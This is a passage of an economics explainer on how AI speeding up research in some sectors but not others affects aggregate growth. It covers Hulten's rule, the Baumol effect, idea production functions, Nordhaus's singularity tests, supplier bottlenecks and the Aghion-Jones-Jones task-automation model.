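# Uneven AI Acceleration Across Research Fields and Aggregate Growth in Multi-Sector Models

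## How fast and slow sectors combine into one growth rate

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and economic growth usually means the yearly rise in GDP after allowing for inflation. That figure covers hospitals, farms, steelworks and software firms, and productivity rises many times faster in some than in others. Artificial intelligence (AI) may well widen the gap. A system that writes and tests code can do much of a software project by itself, but it does less for a drug trial, where doctors have to wait to see how patients respond, or for a new reactor, which engineers have to build before they can test it.

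If AI makes software research ten times faster and leaves the pace of research in biology, energy and manufacturing unchanged, the immediate effect on GDP growth depends mostly on software's share of the economy. The later effect depends on how people spend their money as software gets cheaper, and on how long software research can continue at the faster pace.

### Adding up the sectors

Economists usually track technical progress with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a factory makes 3% more with the same workers and machines, its TFP has risen 3%. Growth accounting, whose history the economist Charles Hulten has traced, splits a rise in output into the parts that come from more capital and from higher TFP. A sector's value added is its sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services, and the value added of all sectors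 sums to GDP.

In 1978 Hulten proved a simple rule for combining sectors. For small changes, economy-wide TFP growth $g$ is a weighted sum of the sectors' own growth rates $g_i$:

$$g \approx \sum_i s_i\, g_i$$

If statisticians measure a sector's productivity from its value added, the weight $s_i$ is the sector's share of GDP, and the weights sum to one. If they measure it from total output, the weight is the sector's sales divided by GDP. These weights, called Domar weights, usually sum to more than one because the steel in a car counts once in the steelmaker's sales and again in the carmaker's.

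A sector that needs 1% fewer inputs for the same output frees resources worth 1% of its sales. In an economy without distortions, workers and machines are already used where they are worth most, so reallocating them after a small change adds no further gain. The calculation can therefore leave out who supplies whom and how easily buyers switch between goods.

Suppose an economy has two sectors, with numbers invented for easy arithmetic. People spend 10% of their money on the output of a fast sector, whose productivity grew 2% a year before AI. They spend the other 90% on the output of a slow sector, where productivity grows 1% a year and AI does not affect research. Aggregate growth before AI is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.1% a year. If AI makes research in the fast sector ten times faster and this raises the sector's productivity growth to 20% a year, aggregate growth initially rises by 1.8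 percentage points, to 2.9%.

The two-sector example leaves out capital, which adds to growth because a richer economy invests more. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, set out the standard result that TFP growth of $g$ eventually produces growth in output per worker of $g/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. With $\alpha$ at one third, each point of TFP growth leads to 1.5 points of growth in output per worker.

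Hulten's rule is only a first-order approximation, so it may be inaccurate for the large changes AI might bring. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that Walmart and electricity production each have sales of around 4% of US GDP. Under the rule, the same percentage loss of productivity in either would do equal damage, but a large loss of electricity would probably do more.

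The oil shocks of the 1970s show how far off the rule can be. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that crude oil output fell 13% below its trend between 1973 and 1980. Oil spending was 1.8% of world GDP in 1972, so the rule gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. But as oil became scarce, its share rose to 7.6% in 1979. Using the average of the two shares gives a loss of 0.61%, almost three times as large. The 13% figure is rough, but the ratio between the two estimates doesn't depend on it.

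### What cheaper software does to spending

Oil became scarce and took a larger share of spending. When a good becomes abundant, its share can rise or fall, depending on the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage rise in the quantity bought of one good relative to another when its relative price falls 1%. If software's relative price falls 10% and σ between software and other goods is 0.5, buyers increase the relative quantity by about 5%, and software's share of spending falls. If σ is 1, they buy about 10% more and the share doesn't change. If σ is 1.5, they buy about 15% more and the share grows. Economists call goods with σ below 1 complements and goods with σ above 1 substitutes.

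Most multi-sector growth models put this into a constant-elasticity aggregator, which combines the output of the fast sector, $Y_F$, and the slow sector, $Y_S$, into one total:

$$Y=\left[a_F^{1/\sigma}\,Y_F^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+a_S^{1/\sigma}\,Y_S^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

The constants $a_F$ and $a_S$ set how much buyers want of each good. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes a simple product of powers, which economists call Cobb-Douglas.) If workers move freely and firms compete, each sector's price falls one for one as its productivity $A$ rises, and the ratio of spending on the two sectors is

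$$\frac{s_F}{s_S}=\frac{a_F}{a_S}\left(\frac{A_F}{A_S}\right)^{\sigma-1}$$

Ngai and Pissarides (2004) derived this relation in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth* for any number of sectors that use both labour and capital. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the faster a sector improves, the more its share of spending shrinks. Employment shifts with spending, so workers move from the fast sector to the slow one.

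That shift has a name. The Baumol effect is the fall in aggregate growth as spending moves towards slow sectors, whose relative prices rise. William Baumol described it in 1967, and both he and William Nordhaus later found it in US data. In the two-sector economy it works as follows, if the fast sector keeps growing at 20% a year and the slow one at 1% (continuous rates):

| σ between the sectors | Fast sector's share after 10 years | Fast sector's share after 20 years | Aggregate growth at the start | Growth after 10 years | Growth after 20 years | Total output after 20 years (start = 100) |
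|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 146 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 179 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 43% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 301 |

At σ = 0.5, the ratio of fast-sector to slow-sector spending starts at 0.1/0.9 and shrinks at 9.5% a year, half the 19-point gap between the sectors' growth rates. After ten years the ratio is 0.043, so the fast sector's share of spending is 4.1% and aggregate growth is 0.041 × 20% + 0.959 × 1%, or about 1.8%.

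All three economies start with the same sectors and the same growth rate, so Hulten's rule gives the same result for each at the start. Twenty years later, one is growing seven times as fast as another. At σ = 0.5, a 55-fold rise in productivity in a tenth of the economy leaves output only about 19% higher than the 122 it would have reached if both sectors had grown at 1%. Infinite productivity in that tenth would raise the gain to just 23%.

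Output of the fast good in that economy still rises almost ninefold in twenty years, even though most workers have left the fast sector, while slow-sector output rises by a third. The growth rate is low because it weights each good by current spending, and people now spend very little on the fast good. At first-year prices, total output would have more than doubled.

The evidence on σ favours complements, but how strong they are depends on which goods or inputs are being compared. Baqaee and Farhi use earlier estimates to set the elasticity at 0.9 between industries' goods in household consumption, 0.5 between labour and purchased inputs in production, and 0.001 (almost no substitution) between inputs from different industries. They chose these values for a model of business cycles, and people can substitute more over decades. In the two-sector economy, growth after twenty years would still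 be 2.3% at σ = 0.9, compared with 1.3% at σ = 0.5.

How fast a sector's share changes also depends on how easily workers can change sector. Baqaee and Farhi compare free movement of labour with none. When a fast sector's productivity rises by a small proportion, its share $s$ changes by $s(1-s)(\sigma-1)$ times that proportion if labour moves freely, and by $s(1-s)(1-1/\sigma)$ times it if workers cannot leave their sector. At σ = 0.5 the second expression is twice the first, so the share drops to 1.6% in ten years instead of twenty. The drop is faster because workers stuck in the fast sector keep producing a good that people already have plenty of, which lowers its price further.

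For the United States, they also measured how much the shifting weights slowed aggregate TFP growth. Aggregate TFP rose 68% between 1948 and 2014. It would have risen 87% if every industry had kept its 1948 weight while its productivity followed the same path. That gap reflects every reason for the shift, including people's tendency to spend more on services as they get richer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of relative prices.

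Baumol went further and claimed that growth would eventually fall to zero. Ngai and Pissarides attribute that claim to his leaving out capital. In their model, one sector, manufacturing, makes the economy's machines as well as a consumer good, and a steady share of employment goes to making the machines. Output measured in units of manufactured goods then grows at a constant rate, even as consumer spending shifts towards the slowest sector. This result depends partly on the choice of unit. Measured against the whole basket of consumer goods, growth still slows, but their equations put its floor above the slowest sector's own rate, because machines keep getting cheaper and every sector uses them. A fast sector that makes capital goods therefore keeps adding to growth in a way that one making only consumer goods does not.

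### Why a jump in research effort fades

The table assumes that the fast sector goes on growing at 20% a year for two decades. A research speed-up doesn't guarantee that. To see why, economists use an idea production function, an equation that gives a field's rate of technical progress from its research effort $L$ and its existing level of technology $A$. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the version that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to AI research:

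$$\dot A = L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}\qquad\text{so}\qquad g_A=\frac{\dot A}{A}=L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here $\dot A$ is the yearly addition to technology and $g_A$ is its growth rate. The exponent λ measures how well research runs in parallel. Ten times the effort brings ten times the progress at λ = 1, but only 3.2 times at λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of attempts to estimate such functions, calls this effect "stepping on toes" and cites a meta-analysis that found it to be fairly strong.

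The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research, or how quickly further progress gets harder. If research effort is fixed, a 1% rise in a field's technology cuts its growth rate by β%. If β is zero, growth stays constant, and if β is negative, each discovery makes the next one easier and growth accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues report that the estimates for traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, all imply a positive β.

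For growth to hold steady with a positive β, effort has to rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. That happens when $\lambda g_L=\beta g_A$, where $g_L$ is the growth rate of effort. Rearranging gives

$$g_A = r\,g_L,\qquad r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

The field's returns to research, $r$, is the percentage by which its technology eventually rises when research input rises 1%. A common estimate of $r$ is the past growth of the field's technology divided by the past growth of its research input. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, applies the same logic to whole economies, where long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows, not on its level. He also argues that US growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than fifty years because increases in education and in the share of people doing research have temporarily raised it.

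A one-off jump in research effort is a lift of that kind. For example, the fast sector might have λ = 1 and β = 1, with research effort and technology both growing 2% a year. If AI then multiplies effort by ten once, and effort goes back to growing at 2%, the sector's growth jumps to 20%. Research then gets harder at that rate too, while effort grows only 2%, so growth falls to 7.6% after ten years and 5.0% after twenty, and eventually returns to 2%. The lasting gain is in the level of technology, which ends up $10^r$ times higher than it would have been, or ten times higher when $r$ is 1.

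This takes longer when β is smaller. With a β of 0.2 and the same starting growth of 2%, the sector would still be growing at about 15% a year after ten years.

With β = 1 and σ = 0.5, the fading research gain and the Baumol effect both slow aggregate growth over time. Growth in the two-sector economy starts at 2.9%, drops to 1.4% after ten years and reaches 1.2% after twenty. Without AI it would have been about 1.1% throughout. Under these assumptions, AI mostly produces a burst of growth lasting perhaps a decade, followed by a permanently higher level of output.

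This treats the jump in effort as a one-time, external event. If software does the research on software, effort rises with technology and the jump can repeat. Replacing $L$ with $A$ in the equation makes progress $A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$, which accelerates whenever λ exceeds β, that is, whenever $r$ is above 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test for this, which is whether the quality of algorithms has historically grown faster than the research inputs behind it.

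Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, for progress in AI research as a whole to accelerate without any growth in outside inputs, a one-unit rise in model capabilities on Epoch AI's index would have to make that research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain per unit at around 9% since coding agents appeared, and rising. They also stress that an acceleration can start and then stop, because the strength of the feedback changes as other inputs run short.

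### Three places where slowness can bind

In the two-sector economy, growth is slow because people can't easily substitute software for other goods, not because of any problem in software research. As software becomes abundant, people still want housing and medical care, and they spend most of their money on them. Speeding up software research further would therefore hardly help. Faster progress in the slow sector would help, as would new products that raise σ by making software a better substitute for what the slow sector sells.

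Slowness can also bind between tasks within research, before any good reaches a buyer. A research project includes reading, coding, running experiments and deciding what to try next, and AI may do some of these far better than others. If σ between tasks is below 1, the tasks that still need people come to govern the pace, much as slow goods govern aggregate growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an exact ceiling. When AI can do a fraction $f$ of research tasks and has unlimited computing power for them, the research capacity of $L$ people is at most

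$$\bar R = L\,(1-f)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

At σ = 0.5, automating half the tasks can raise research capacity no more than fourfold, and automating 90% no more than a hundredfold. For the tenfold speed-up in the opening question, AI would have to take over at least 68% of the tasks in software research if σ is 0.5 and λ is 1. Aghion and colleagues use the same structure in their idea production function and find that a single round of automation raises the level of technology but does not change its long-run growth rate if β is positive.

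Slow progress in one research field can also limit the gains from faster progress in another. A carmaker with excellent driving software may still have to wait for better batteries, which more programming won't supply. In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) use US data to test the hypothesis that an industry's success in innovating depends on complementary innovations among its suppliers. If so, progress concentrated in computing and electronics does less for downstream industries than the same amount of progress spread evenly. They estimate that US manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast in 1997–2007 if the variation in TFP growth between industries had stayed at its 1977–1987 level.

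That very large effect deserves some caution. A published *Comment on "Bottlenecks"* objects that the analysis doesn't address the main changes in US productivity growth since the Second World War: the slowdown after the early 1970s, the speed-up in the mid-1990s and the slowdown a decade later. An explanation of slow productivity growth ought to fit the timing of these changes.

Links between fields can also raise growth. Better software can speed up the design of drugs or batteries, and the extra output can pay for more research in every field. A research spillover is a gain in one field's research that comes from progress in another. The two-sector economy has no such spillovers, so its slow sector grows at 1% whatever happens in software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth can become explosive, with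 output rising towards infinity in finite time, if spillovers and reinvested output together outweigh diminishing returns.

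## What fast progress in computing did to US growth after 1950

For about eighty years computing has improved far faster than the rest of the economy, so its history is the best available test of the two-sector economy. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimates that the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. This must be a continuous rate, because his chart spans about sixteen powers of ten, and it means each year's cost was about 41% below the previous year's. Yet US total factor productivity growth peaked in the 1950s, when few firms owned a computer, and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014.

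### Baumol's argument and Nordhaus's test of it

William Baumol wrote *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* in 1967 with city finances in mind, not computers. His model economy has two sectors that use only labour. Output per worker grows at a constant rate $g_F$ in the fast sector and doesn't grow in the slow one. Wages rise at $g_F$ in both, because otherwise the slow sector would lose its workers. In the fast sector, output per worker rises as quickly as the wage, so the cost of each unit stays constant. In the slow sector, a concert needs as many musicians as before but their wages have risen, so its relative price keeps rising for as long as the productivity gap lasts.

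Baumol then supposed that people keep buying the two outputs in a fixed ratio, which amounts to σ = 0 between them, so workers move steadily to the slow sector. If there are $K$ slow-sector workers for each fast-sector worker at the start, aggregate growth at time $t$ is

$$g(t)=\frac{g_F}{1+K e^{g_F t}}$$

Aggregate growth equals the fast sector's growth rate, $g_F$, times the fraction of workers still employed there. If $g_F$ is 4% and workers are split evenly at the start, growth begins at 2% a year and falls to about 0.5% after fifty years.

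Baumol expected only some slow sectors to behave this way. In 1968 he wrote that some sectors, like the building of stately homes, would tend to disappear as their costs rose, while others, like education, would take up a growing share of national income. He later told Nordhaus that he saw the problem as a disease of costs, not of growth. So it would take data to find out whether slow sectors had dragged down US growth.

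Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, took it up with government accounts for 67 industries from 1948 to 2001. He regressed each industry's growth in prices, output, spending, hours and wages on its productivity growth. He ran the regressions over several sets of periods, with both TFP and labour productivity, and gave most weight to 28 industries whose output statisticians can measure fairly well, such as farming, metals and airlines. For those 28, the average results were:

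| Outcome | Effect of one extra point of productivity growth on the outcome's yearly growth, in points | Standard error | Baumol's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −0.97 | 0.13 | Held |
| Real output | +0.76 | 0.09 | Held |
| Spending (nominal value added) | −0.21 | 0.18 | Right direction, but statistically weak |
| Hours worked | −0.26 | 0.10 | Held overall, reversed within manufacturing |
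| Wages | +0.06 | 0.07 | No clear sign that slow industries pay less |

Prices fell almost one for one as productivity rose, so buyers received nearly all the gains from technical progress. Their response to those prices corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of roughly 0.75 between industries' outputs, so the outputs are complements, though not strong ones. Manufacturing is probably the exception, because a US factory that cuts its price can take sales from imports.

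The standard errors are too small because they treat overlapping regressions as independent. Errors in price indexes could also produce some of the pattern. If statisticians overstate an industry's inflation, they understate both its output and its productivity, so the two appear to move together. The link is weak for spending, which is measured without a price index.

To measure the drag on growth, Nordhaus fixed each industry's share of output at its level in a chosen year and recalculated aggregate TFP growth for 1948–2001. Growth is 1.49% a year with 1948 shares and 0.85% with 2001 shares. The difference, 0.64 percentage points a year, is his estimate of the drag over the whole period, which he summarizes as slightly more than half a point.

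Both of those economies are hypothetical. Actual TFP growth, with shares shifting each year, was 1.12%, so the shift lowered growth by 0.37 points a year compared with an economy that kept its 1948 mix. Baqaee and Farhi's similar comparison for 1948–2014 gives only about 0.16 points. Nordhaus later estimated a still smaller effect in consumer spending, about 0.1 points a year across 89 categories from 1929 to 2012. I would therefore treat half a point as the top of the range.

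Computing also accounts for little of the shift. The industries where spending grew most slowly were leather goods, railways, farming, coal mining and textiles. All had strong productivity growth, but Nordhaus thinks they declined largely because of rising incomes, substitute products and foreign competition.

### Why computing stayed a small part of the economy

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, shows that information technology (IT) has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% of US value added since 1985, even though people now carry about 100 million times more transistors than in the early 1970s. Jones attributes this to rapid price declines that cancelled out the growth in quantity.

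If IT and everything else were strong complements and IT's uses had stayed fixed, however, its share should have collapsed. At σ = 0.5, forty years of IT productivity growing 10 points a year faster than productivity in the rest of the economy would have shrunk a 4% share to about 0.6%. The share didn't shrink, which suggests that new uses made up for falling prices, as computers spread from payrolls and laboratories to phones, video and shopping. Consumer data fit this explanation. Nordhaus found that the share of household spending on six "new economy" categories, including internet services and telecommunications, rose in every period while the group's prices fell. But he found no consistent sign that demand within the group was elastic, which is what one would expect if new products caused much of the rise.

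Under Hulten's rule, with IT at a 4% share, 10 points of IT productivity growth add 0.4 points to aggregate growth, which is substantial for an economy whose TFP grows about 1% a year. IT productivity can't have risen as fast as the cost of computation fell, because IT alone would then have added about 2.1 points a year, nearly twice the TFP growth of the whole country. IT firms also sell software, networks and support, which must have improved much more slowly than raw calculation. The price of running an AI model could likewise be a misleading measure of productivity at the firms that sell or use AI.

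### Tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus also asked what it would take for computing to raise growth without limit, which he calls a singularity. In his model all capital is information capital, and every other input counts as labour. Output growth is

$$g_Y=\alpha\,(g_A+g_K)+(1-\alpha)\,g_L$$

where α is capital's share of income, $g_A$ the growth in the productivity of capital, $g_K$ the growth in its quantity and $g_L$ the growth of labour. If σ between information capital and labour is below 1, α shrinks towards zero and output eventually grows no faster than the labour force. If σ is above 1, α rises towards 1. Extra output then buys more capital, each unit of capital keeps getting more productive, and growth accelerates indefinitely. In a simulation with σ at 1.25 and capital productivity rising 10% a year, growth goes off the chart after about 70 years.

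This can only happen through production. If consumers readily substitute IT for other goods, aggregate growth rises towards the IT sector's growth rate but does not exceed it.

The model led Nordhaus to six tests, which reached their final published form in Nordhaus (2021). The 2017 version, with data to about 2014, gave these results:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US evidence | Result |
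|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 between capital and labour | About 1 overall; above 1 for information capital, but perhaps not for its equipment part since 2000 | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity growth | Peak in the 1950s, slow since 1970 | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
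| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Up, mainly through intellectual property; computer equipment's share fell recently | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Rapid productivity growth outside IT, from IT gains that statisticians missed | No broad increase | Negative |

The dates come from extending past trends in a straight line until capital's share reaches 80%, when simulated growth passes 20% a year. If the model is right, they are probably too late, because a straight line leaves out the acceleration that the model predicts. The tests would also have given little warning of a change that began after 2014, and large language models arrived later.

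Newer data have reopened the productivity growth test more than any other. Fortune (2026) reported a revival of US productivity in 2025. It quoted Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who concluded that AI was contributing a great deal because output in information and communication industries rose in the third quarter while employment fell. The Economist's sceptical *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reported that generative AI was used in only 5.7% of working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. I'd move this test from negative to undecided, but no further, because one good year falls far short of the sustained acceleration in Nordhaus's model, and the revival of the 1990s didn't last.

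Heavy spending on AI data centres has probably also raised information capital's share of the capital stock since 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows Nordhaus's six indicators, but cautions that even if all six pointed towards a take-off, that would not prove one is coming.

### Whether uneven progress slows innovation

The Baumol effect works through spending, whereas the supplier bottlenecks described earlier would slow innovation itself. Acemoglu and colleagues model the rate at which industry $i$ makes innovations as a function of the technology $A_j$ of its suppliers:

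$$\phi_i=H\Big(\sum_j \omega_{ij}\,h(A_j)\Big)$$

Here $\omega_{ij}$ is supplier $j$'s share of the industry's spending on inputs, and $H$ and $h$ are increasing functions. If $h$ flattens as technology improves, an advance by a leading supplier helps less than the same advance by a lagging one. A wider spread among suppliers then means fewer innovations for a given average level of technology. If $h$ became steeper instead, industries would benefit mainly from their best suppliers, and a wider spread would help.

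They estimated this with data on 462 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007, plus 42 industries outside manufacturing from 1987. Government input-output tables supplied each industry's spending on every other industry's products. For each five-year period, they related an industry's TFP growth to the average $M$ and the variance $V$ of its suppliers' TFP growth:

$$\Delta \text{TFP}_{i}=b_M M_i+b_V V_i+\text{controls},\qquad V_i=\sum_j \omega_{ij}\,(\Delta \text{TFP}_j-M_i)^2$$

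In manufacturing, $b_M$ is 0.81 and $b_V$ is −0.74, with a standard error of 0.12 on $b_V$. Doubling the variance is associated with about 0.9 points less TFP growth. The estimate of $b_V$ is −0.91 when each industry has its own trend and −0.62 when larger industries get more weight. The estimate for the whole economy is less certain. With industries weighted by sales and no separate trends, it is −0.30 with a standard error of 0.28, so the true value could easily be zero.

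The variance of TFP growth across manufacturing industries tripled, from about 0.002 before the mid-1970s to 0.006. TFP grew faster in computers, storage devices and semiconductors, while pharmaceuticals, basic chemicals and turbine generators were among the lagging industries that mattered most to their customers. Makers of surgical instruments, gas engines and industrial valves had some of the most uneven TFP growth among their suppliers. The rise in variance is noticeably smaller without the computer and electronics sector.

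The doubling of manufacturing productivity growth mentioned earlier comes from applying the sales-weighted estimate to this rise. Growth in 1997–2007 was 3.3%, measured over five-year periods, and would have been 6.5% if the variance had stayed at its 1977–87 level. The paper's introduction describes growth as slightly faster than in earlier decades, but its results section describes a mild slowdown.

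The counterfactual spreads suppliers' growth more evenly while keeping the average the same, so it does not show that slower progress in computing would have helped. In a smaller version, Acemoglu and colleagues cut the growth of the ten fastest industries by a fifth and shift it to the slower half, which adds 0.6 points to manufacturing TFP growth. Whether such a shift is possible in practice depends on why the slow industries are slow. For example, moving research money from chips to drugs keeps average progress constant only if progress costs about the same in both.

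The regression also can't be extrapolated to the gaps that AI might open up. If a supplier accounts for 5% of an industry's inputs and the other suppliers have no TFP growth, the baseline coefficients imply that the supplier's progress helps the industry until its TFP has risen about 57% in five years. Beyond that, the equation implies that further progress hurts the industry, which the underlying model rules out. In the two-sector example, the fast sector grows 19 points a year faster than the slow one, which would put it far past that limit.

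### How far the estimates show cause and effect

An industry and its suppliers may respond to the same events, which could create a correlation without any bottleneck. To address this, Acemoglu and colleagues predicted the progress of US suppliers from TFP growth in the same industries in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The estimate hardly changed, from −0.88 to −0.90, but its standard error more than doubled to 0.39. The European figures predict the US ones only weakly, though a method designed for weak predictors gives similar results. My main doubt is that using European data removes shocks specific to the United States but not worldwide ones. A new generation of chips that changes both an American equipment maker and its suppliers will show up in the European data too.

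Other checks support their reading. The future variance of suppliers' growth doesn't predict an industry's current slowdown, as it might if some slow-moving trend caused both. Controlling for suppliers' prices and employment makes little difference, which counts against the idea that the result is just the Baumol effect showing up in measured TFP. Similar regressions for nine countries, including the United States, also give a negative estimate.

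Patents should give the most direct evidence on innovation, but the results are mixed. Technology classes that cite fields with uneven patent growth later patent less, with an estimate of −0.96. That estimate shrinks to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.26, when the broad patent class that includes computers is excluded. Among individual firms, the *future* variance of the cited fields predicts current patenting even after controlling for current variance, so the patent data fail a check that the productivity data pass.

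I think the evidence makes a bottleneck effect plausible but leaves its size very uncertain. Much of the variation comes from a single fast sector, and Acemoglu and colleagues call the magnitudes "suggestive but far from definitive".

### Objections to the lesson from computing

Computing may have raised growth a great deal without the statistics showing it. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that economists had no good way to measure what Silicon Valley was producing. Nordhaus agrees that the official figures understate some gains, such as those from mobile phones. But much IT is sold to other businesses. If statisticians undercount the improvement in a hospital's computers, the hospital seems to produce more from the same inputs, and its measured TFP rises. Nordhaus found no broad rise in measured TFP outside IT. Acemoglu and colleagues add that statisticians surely missed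 many gains in the decades after 1945 as well, so mismeasurement explains a slowdown only if it got worse. These replies are weaker for services such as health and education, where official output figures often measure inputs.

The productivity revival of roughly 1995 to 2004 is harder to explain with the bottleneck account. Computing was advancing much faster than other industries in the 1990s, so a drag from uneven progress should have been growing, but aggregate growth rose. In Nordhaus's figures, TFP growth increased from 0.59% a year in 1973–89 to 1.13% in 1989–2001. With industry shares held at their 1948 levels, it still rose, from 1.27% to 1.73%, so the improvement came from faster progress within industries, not from a better mix of them.

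The two can be reconciled if the direct gains from computing outweighed the drag for a while. But Acemoglu and colleagues compare 1987–97 with 1997–2007, and the revival straddles those two decades, so their counterfactual can't show whether the drag came at the right time. The *Comment on "Bottlenecks"* attributes this limitation to their main manufacturing dataset. John Fernald, who discussed the paper, also pointed out that the data don't fully subtract purchased inputs. They reran the main regressions with an adjusted series and got similar estimates, which helps with the purchased-inputs problem but not with the timing.

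The revival suggests that a sector with fast progress and a few percent of value added can raise national growth for several years, but it isn't evidence that the increase lasts.

AI might break the pattern because it can do research, not just speed up calculation. Jones observes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Nordhaus uses pilots to show how much the last human task matters. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit. A system that could also automate further tasks by itself might do so faster than new work for people appears, which earlier computers never did.

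Jones expects most of the gains to come only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. The history of the drug industry suggests that this could take a long time, since pharmaceutical manufacturing was still among the worst bottlenecks in 1997–2007, after half a century of falling computing prices.

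## How Aghion, Jones and Jones modelled slow tasks in production and research

Charles Jones's view that most of the gains from AI will come late builds on a model that Aghion and colleagues circulated in October 2017 and published as a book chapter in 2019. They moved Baumol's argument from sectors to tasks. Output grows more slowly in tasks done by people than in tasks done by machines, because a country can keep adding machines but has a limited number of workers. They applied the model first to making goods and then to research.

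### Two forces on capital's share

Aghion, Jones and Jones started from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which each task needs labour until it is automated and capital afterwards. In Zeira's model σ between tasks is 1, so capital's share of income equals the automated fraction of tasks. Automation therefore raises capital's share and, through the $1/(1-\alpha)$ multiplier described earlier, the growth rate. Automating half of all tasks instead of a third would raise growth in output per worker from 1.5% to 2% for each percentage point of TFP growth. But US growth and capital's share stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century despite continuing automation.

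Aghion and colleagues set σ between tasks below 1. Their economy has a very large number of equally important tasks. Machines do a fraction $f$ of them, so each automated task gets $K/f$ units of capital, and each remaining task gets $L/(1-f)$ workers. If $A$ is technology that raises the output of every task, total output is

$$Y=A\left[f^{1/\sigma}K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+(1-f)^{1/\sigma}L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

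and the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's is

$$\frac{s_K}{s_L}=\left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{1/\sigma}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{-(1-\sigma)/\sigma}$$

The first term rises as machines take over more tasks. The second falls as capital accumulates, because automated tasks get cheaper and people spend less on them. This is the Baumol effect again. For example, capital earns a third of income if σ is 0.5, half the tasks are automated and there are two units of capital per worker. Automating 60% of tasks would raise that share to 53%, while doubling the capital stock instead would cut it to 20%.

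The two forces cancel when the ratio $f/(1-f)$ grows at $1-\sigma$ times the growth rate of capital per worker, but the model has no mechanism that makes this happen.

When σ is below 1, automation acts more like an increase in labour than an increase in the productivity of capital. If machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, each task left to people gets twice as many workers. Capital is spread over more tasks, but this matters less as long as each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour.

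### Steady growth with almost everything automated

Suppose machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year, and there is no other technical progress. At θ = 1%, people do about 37% of tasks after a century and 5% after three centuries. With a constant workforce, output eventually grows at

$$g_Y=\frac{\theta}{1-\sigma}$$

which is 2% a year if σ is 0.5. In a simulation with this long-run growth rate, capital's share climbs from zero and levels off at about one third. One set of numbers that gives this result is σ = 0.5, with investment at 21% of output and 5% of the capital stock wearing out each year.

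So workers eventually earn two thirds of all income for doing a tiny fraction of the tasks. Their work is essential, and it stays expensive because people are scarce relative to machines. Industries that automated early, such as farming, keep shrinking as a share of GDP, while newly automated tasks take their place in capital's share of income.

This only works if investment keeps up with automation. With the numbers above, if θ were more than 8%, capital's share would rise to 100% and growth would settle at 16% a year, the fastest rate at which the economy could add machines.

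The assumption of no other technical progress is harder to accept, because tractors have improved greatly since they replaced horses. If $A$ also grows, the growth rate, capital's share or both tend to rise. In a second simulation, $A$ grows 2% a year and automation proceeds at the pace that keeps capital's share constant for 150 years. Growth accelerates throughout this period because a rising fraction of tasks benefits from capital accumulation. When automation stops, growth falls back towards 2%.

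A third simulation switches automation on and off every 30 years and produces periods of slow growth with a high capital share, somewhat like recent US history. In *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, Trammell (2023) finds this version ad hoc and prefers the first. He argues that capital's share has risen over the long run, and that the first simulation explains the rise without making capital and labour substitutes.

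The direct evidence is weak. Carmakers installed more than 56% of the new industrial robots bought in 2014, but across industries, robot adoption between 2004 and 2014 had little correlation with changes in capital's share of income. Opposing forces could explain this, but changes in market power or unions could also have hidden a stronger effect.

### The same tasks inside research

For research, Aghion and colleagues simplify production to $Y=AL$, so goods need only workers and ideas, and move the task structure into the idea production function:

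$$\dot A=A^{1-\beta}\left[f^{1/\sigma}K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+(1-f)^{1/\sigma}S^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $S$ is the number of researchers, and $f$ and σ now refer to research tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones set λ to 1, so research runs perfectly in parallel.

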